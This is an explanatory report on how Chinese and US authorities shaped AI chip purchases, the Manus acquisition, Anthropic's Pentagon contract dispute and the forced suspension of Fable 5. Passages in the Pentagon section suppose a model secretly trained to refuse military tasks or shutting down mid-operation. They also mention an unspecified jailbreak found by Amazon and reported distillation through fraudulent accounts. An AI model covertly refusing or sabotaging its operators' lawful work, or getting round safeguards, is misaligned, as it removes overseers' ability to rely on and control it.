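Chinese officials give many instructions as guidance, by calling executives or summoning them to a meeting. They usually publish nothing, so a company has no text to challenge in court. Guidance often carries no stated penalty, but companies know that regulators can hurt them in other ways. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Five months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.

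Other measures are binding. Since August 2023, a company has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC has also given instructions about chips, and a company that needs its approval for the next model has a reason to follow them. Customs officers can stop chips at the border even if a company has decided to buy them.

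The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that the travelers might reveal secrets.

Since 2021, foreign investors have had to notify the government before they take control of a Chinese company in a sensitive field such as key technologies or internet services. An investor can have control with less than half the shares if it can influence the company's decisions, staff or technology (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, leads the review with the commerce ministry. The review can last 105 working days or longer, and the reviewers can order the parties to reverse a purchase.

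### The H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D

Soon after Washington agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. The suspicion had some basis, since Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act, which included location checks. While Beijing reviewed Nvidia's chips, it urged companies to buy Chinese ones, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. By about August, Beijing had in effect blocked the H20.

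In September, four people told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's chips and were seeking reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders.

That month the CAC told companies to stop testing and cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). They reportedly told their suppliers to stop all work on the chip (Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*).

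This is the clearest case of companies obeying promptly, but doing so may have cost them little. Reuters had just reported that demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was weak because buyers thought it too expensive for what it could do.

### Rationing the H200

The H200 was worth much more to the Chinese companies. Reuters reported that they had already ordered more than two million H200s, but The Decoder (2026) describes Alibaba and ByteDance as ready to order over 200,000 each once Beijing agreed. The difference matters because if companies ordered before Beijing decided, they were gambling on its approval rather than waiting for it.

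In mid-January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that Nvidia's H200 chips could not enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One person quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*, a Reuters report, called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not define "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes the vague wording as deliberate. It made companies ask about each purchase and let the government change its policy without withdrawing an order.

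The policy changed within weeks. Later that month the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. DeepSeek also received conditional approval, and the NDRC was to settle the terms (DQIndia's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia H200 chips*). Officials had discussed requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each purchase. One source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet using them to place orders.

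The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, but at first no chips arrived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total for all buyers might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

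Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips by mid-August. Together, that was about 1% of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. American licences let each company buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those chips to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Regulators told companies they could use the chips in Hong Kong. Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Hong Kong has too few data centres for large numbers of H200s and may lack the electricity to run them.

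Chinese companies were already using Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that such training had increased since the United States restricted the H20 that April. Training abroad got around the American ban on selling them chips, and the hardware never passed through Chinese customs. DeepSeek, which had stocked up on Nvidia chips before the bans, was an exception and trained in China.

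Beijing also relaxed its position on a less powerful Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many they planned to buy, and told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

### DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips

A company could avoid Nvidia more easily if it only needed chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to develop R2, the planned successor to the R1 model that had made it famous in January 2025, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but the training did not succeed, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025). DeepSeek went back to Nvidia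 for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference.

The Financial Times reported that the Ascend chips were less stable, exchanged data more slowly and came with worse software. These faults are much more serious in training than in inference. A training run lasts weeks, and a failure in a few chips can interrupt all the others. Answering a user's question takes only a small group of chips, and if one group fails, the company can send the question to another.

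DeepSeek planned to launch its R2 model in May 2025 but missed the date, according to Fudzilla's *DeepSeek's R2 model delayed* (2025), and by mid-August the model was about three months late. Huawei's chips may not explain the whole delay, since the Financial Times also reported that preparing the training data had taken longer than expected. Meanwhile, Alibaba used some of DeepSeek's core methods in its Qwen3 model and gained on its rival, according to TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems*.

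It is unclear how much choice DeepSeek had. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that officials told it to use Huawei chips after Washington banned the H20 in April. Fudzilla puts the attempt to use them after the launch of R1 in January. The earlier date fits better, because a company that changed chips in late April would probably not have expected to launch in May. If so, officials asked DeepSeek to give up Nvidia while it could still legally buy the H20.

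DeepSeek tried to do what officials wanted and stopped when it didn't work. There is no sign that officials punished it, and the following January they allowed it to buy Nvidia's H200s. They may have accepted that DeepSeek could not yet do without Nvidia, or they may never have meant their encouragement as an order.

### Manus and the move to Singapore

A company that disliked Beijing's rules could also try to leave. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and laid off employees in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By December its sales were running at $100 million a year and growing 20% a month (*China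 Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*). Meta then bought the company for about $2 billion.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the sale had broken rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or export controls. Meta said in March that the deal was legal and that it expected a good outcome. That same month, officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China, according to people cited in a Reuters report that Quartz (2026) summarizes.

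On April 27 the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement and required everyone involved to withdraw. The statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). This was the first time China had used its 2021 investment rules to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

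The NDRC gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer them. Zhou thinks the government objected to losing technology, data and engineers to an American competitor, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape its rules. According to O'Melveny, officials chose this instrument because export and data rules would not have let them reverse a change of ownership, and competition law would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision.

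Manus moved openly, so its move was not evasion. It assumed that a Singaporean company was outside Beijing's authority, but the NDRC looked instead at where the technology and the founders came from. The United States takes a similar approach when it asks whether Megaspeed is really Chinese.

Meta complied, and from the start of June it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). Facebook does not operate in China, but advertisers based there brought Meta about $18 billion in revenue in 2024, roughly nine times the price of Manus. Resisting would have put that revenue at risk, and Manus's founders were reportedly unable to leave China.

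Early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that, to satisfy regulators, it would delete data that some users had generated since the sale on December 29. By early September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

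### Do Chinese companies simply obey?

None of the four large buyers is known to have sued over an instruction about chips or publicly criticized one. In the United States, Apple and Anthropic have openly refused their government. The common claim that Chinese companies simply obey is correct if obeying means not resisting publicly.

The companies' private conduct is less uniform. They dropped the RTX Pro 6000D as soon as the CAC told them to, but kept asking about the H20 after officials had discouraged it. They sought large numbers of H200s but reportedly held back when the conditions were unattractive. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, though Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. The companies generally seem to obey specific orders quickly but test the limits of vague ones.

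Chinese AI companies that train models abroad may be complying with Beijing's guidance rather than evading it. By August 2026, regulators wanted companies to keep most of their Nvidia H200 chips outside the mainland. That left mainland demand for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while still giving the AI companies some use of American hardware. Alibaba also designs AI chips, so it can gain as well as lose when the government keeps Nvidia out.

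Low chip imports are also weak evidence that companies were willing to comply, because when customs officers turn chips away, imports stay low even if companies would have ignored Beijing's instructions.

Nearly all the evidence about chip purchases comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times first reported that the CAC had told companies to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Many outlets repeated the account of DeepSeek's failure with Huawei chips, but it appears to rest on three people who spoke to the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE credits the account to Reuters, which can give the impression that two outlets reported it independently.

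Reports based on anonymous sources may also overstate companies' frustration, because employees who want more Nvidia chips have more reason to talk to reporters than employees who are content with Huawei's.

Lutnick confirmed on the record that Beijing was blocking purchases, although he wanted the sales to go ahead and had an interest in blaming China for the delay. In September 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson complained of "China's own limits on US imports", and according to its accounts, the company sold few H20s after August 2025. This evidence supports the claim that Beijing restricted purchases, but it reveals little about how the companies responded in private. The Manus case is much better documented, because the NDRC published its order and Manus announced the separation itself.

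The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips threatens the companies' overseas computing. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports Alibaba's warning that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. If Alibaba loses access to Nvidia chips there, it will depend more on the chips that Beijing lets it import and those that Chinese chipmakers can supply.

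## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to supply its AI model, Claude, for two uses that the company had excluded, and it was willing to pay. Unlike companies facing government restrictions on chip sales and purchases, Anthropic therefore stood to lose money by refusing rather than by obeying.

### The disputed term

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the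 Northern District of California, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

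Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote existing law. For example, government agencies can lawfully buy some commercial data about Americans, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles that human analysts would never have time to compile. "All lawful uses" could therefore include much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

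### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could support. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force, and officials, unlike company executives, answer to the public for what they do within those limits. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

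The Pentagon also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic in a crisis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

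Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it trains every new version. It could in principle train one to refuse certain military tasks, and the Pentagon's tests might not reveal this. Ending Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon would not have removed Claude from the department's systems, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the department. An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the government's later actions but also found that Claude raised "vendor reliability issues".

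### The deadline and the bans

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A supplier can be both hard to replace and unreliable, but an official who feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably not want to force it to supply more.

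Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, but did not cite a statute. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

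Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memorandum that justified the designations and called Anthropic a "hostile party". The negotiations failed, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

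The military used Claude throughout the dispute. According to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of the ban.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Duffy writes that the government had never publicly designated a company under the 2010 law and had publicly used the 2018 law only once, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco.

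| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 law (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it does not work as needed |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and the wider bans | April 8: left the designation in force |
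| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The D.C. Circuit's April order decided only whether to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also agreed to hear the case quickly.

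### Judge Lin's ruling

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years, given the company a Top Secret clearance, and recorded no supply-chain concern until after the dispute became public.

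Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law, because openly insisting on a contract term differs from an adversary's covert sabotage. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government offered no evidence that this was possible and stopped relying on the claim. The government's remaining worry, about hidden changes in future versions, applied to many other technology suppliers.

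The Pentagon had not followed its own procedures either. Its regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work, but did not say which ones he had considered. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

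Anthropic argued, citing the steel seizure case of 1952, that the president had no power to order the government-wide ban. Lin found that it had not shown this, but she relied on other grounds to block most of the agencies from carrying out the ban.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the fullest account of the opinion, quotes Katsas as writing that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern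 about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its support for AI regulation. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires, but the judges considered any error harmless because Anthropic had since received the Pentagon's reasons and responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider.

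Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

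### Weighing the two rulings

The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about retaliation, even though Hegseth made both designations on the same day and for largely the same reasons. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which were much more hostile than the formal papers.

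The order of events supports the D.C. Circuit's view of what triggered the designation. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic unless it accepted the term. Lin took one government filing to mean that accepting would not have prevented the designation, but this is hard to reconcile with Michael's March 4 email, which suggests that the Pentagon still wanted a deal.

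Lin better explains why the punishment was so broad. The Pentagon could remove Claude from military systems without a ban at the federal housing finance agency, and without forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use it in its civilian business. The refusal probably caused the designation, and anger at Anthropic's public criticism probably made the other measures harsher.

The majority's reasoning is weakest on the lack of notice to Anthropic. In August the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The court held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company respond before applying such a label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. The Pentagon claimed urgency in Anthropic's case, yet it gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

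### After the September ruling

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company complained that it had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

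For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Lawyers at Blank Rome nevertheless advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Some cautious companies may therefore boycott Anthropic, even though the government admits it had no authority to order a boycott.

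The administration has not treated Anthropic consistently. The White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model in April, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. In September, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company, Michael said publicly that the designation still stood. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

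### What refusing cost

The Pentagon agreement could bring Anthropic at most $100 million a year on average, but the company feared losing much more from other customers. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the agreement could bring in an average year.

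This was Anthropic's own forecast, and the widest bans lasted only four weeks before Lin blocked them. Anthropic claims the designation has already cost it billions, Reuters reports. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes smaller losses. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation.

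The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction had by then removed most of the pressure. The growth shows that the dispute did not cripple the company, but it does not show that refusing the Pentagon won it customers.

The refusal went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, much as Henry Ford's refusal to build British aircraft engines had in 1940. Hegseth had specified the penalty three days before the deadline. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity, and a reputation for caution may well help it attract customers and staff, but any such benefit was uncertain.

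Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract term does not show that it would also defy an order to withhold its models. The order it obeyed in June 2026 was binding, and the contract term was not. The government can also often buy from a competitor when one company refuses to supply a model, but if one company refuses to withhold a model from a rival country, that country can get it even if every other company obeys.

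### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Duffy reports that OpenAI said it had ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also said it had obtained all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, along with additional safeguards.

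If that is right, it is hard to see why the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound, and may mostly restate what the law already forbids, because Hegseth's January memorandum required every AI contract to allow any lawful use. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his company's place.

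OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy regards this as OpenAI's only real means of enforcing them, but the penalties imposed on Anthropic show how expensive leaving a government contract can be.

Hegseth's memorandum also covers Google and xAI, so any new Pentagon contract with either company should permit all lawful uses. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some of those suppliers' employees did share the concerns, and a group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

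## Government limits on AI model releases, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon wanted to do more with Claude than Anthropic allowed. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic withhold its newest models from people who were already using them. Two AI companies had already excluded Chinese users on their own initiative.

### Limits the companies set themselves

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from July 9 it would block their access to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI had never officially served China, but developers there had reached its models through foreign servers and resellers. The company did not say how much revenue it gave up. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies offered these developers their own models for free or at low prices. Eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's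 cloud service, which Microsoft said had not changed.

Anthropic also excluded users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operated. A Chinese group could no longer buy access to Claude through an office in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Anthropic's sales were then running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%.

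US export controls required neither step, because BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export. Anthropic said that Chinese-controlled customers might have to share data with their government and could use Claude to develop competing models. The second reason concerns both business and security. One way to develop a competing model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If so, its limits mainly stopped customers who did not hide their identities.

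### A voluntary review

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government test their new models before release. The testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. More testing agreements followed in May 2026. CAISI could report problems to a developer but could not stop a release.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It let developers choose to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before release, and gave agencies 60 days to work out the procedure. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

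Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Officials later complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The procedure was voluntary and did not yet exist, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have broken it. The company says the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company had notified the government several times and received no objection.

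Officials already distrusted Anthropic, and not only because of the Pentagon dispute. In April the company had offered an earlier Mythos model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the added organizations, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

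Anthropic cut off the telecommunications company when the government asked. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had acted without such a threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### From release to shutdown

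Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.

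Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and the morning of Friday, June 12, according to Axios.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
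| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An official, quoted by Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take down both models | An Anthropic source, quoted by Axios |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out with both models still online | Follows from the same account |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order | Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) |
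| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

### Did Anthropic refuse?

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. According to Nolan's summary of a Politico report, Amodei argued on several calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

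Both accounts agree that Amodei disputed the seriousness of the problem and that the models were still online when the order came, so he must have declined to withdraw them when officials asked. It is unclear whether he offered to fix the problem instead. Anthropic later produced a fix, but the government did not lift the order until 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic was unlikely to produce a repair that satisfied officials within 90 minutes, so the choice Sacks described was in practice a demand to withdraw the model.

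The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Politico's reporting, says senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to get a voluntary takedown. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. If Amazon called on Thursday night, as Axios reports, less than 24 hours passed before the order, so officials probably spent some of the reported 24 hours talking among themselves.

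Lawyers at HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) both say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order itself. Axios and Fortune report that the 90-minute deadline came before the order, which fits the other facts better. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, and the models stayed online for more than four and a half hours after it arrived. If the company had been given 90 minutes to comply, it would have been about three hours late, but officials do not appear to have accused it of that.

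Anthropic responded differently to the two directives. It kept arguing after it received a demand at 1 p.m. with no stated legal basis. At 5:21 p.m. it received a binding order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that warned of civil and criminal penalties, and it complied that night while protesting in public.

Anthropic had reasonable technical grounds for objecting. It found in tests that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order took good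 tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

Officials may have known something these experts did not. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, although the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company. Officials also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. That statement and the NSA's earlier push for controls suggest that the jailbreak prompted the order but was not the only reason for it.

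### Deemed exports

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, Anthropic would need a licence to show controlled technology to a French engineer in its San Francisco office on a work visa if it would need one to send that technology to France. The rule would stop applying once she had a green card, because lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

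Licence requirements normally depend on the country, but Lutnick's order required a licence for foreign persons of every nationality, including those who worked for Anthropic. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation had never before been used against all foreigners.

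It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers used to compute that answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that merely having potential access to technology is not a "release". The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

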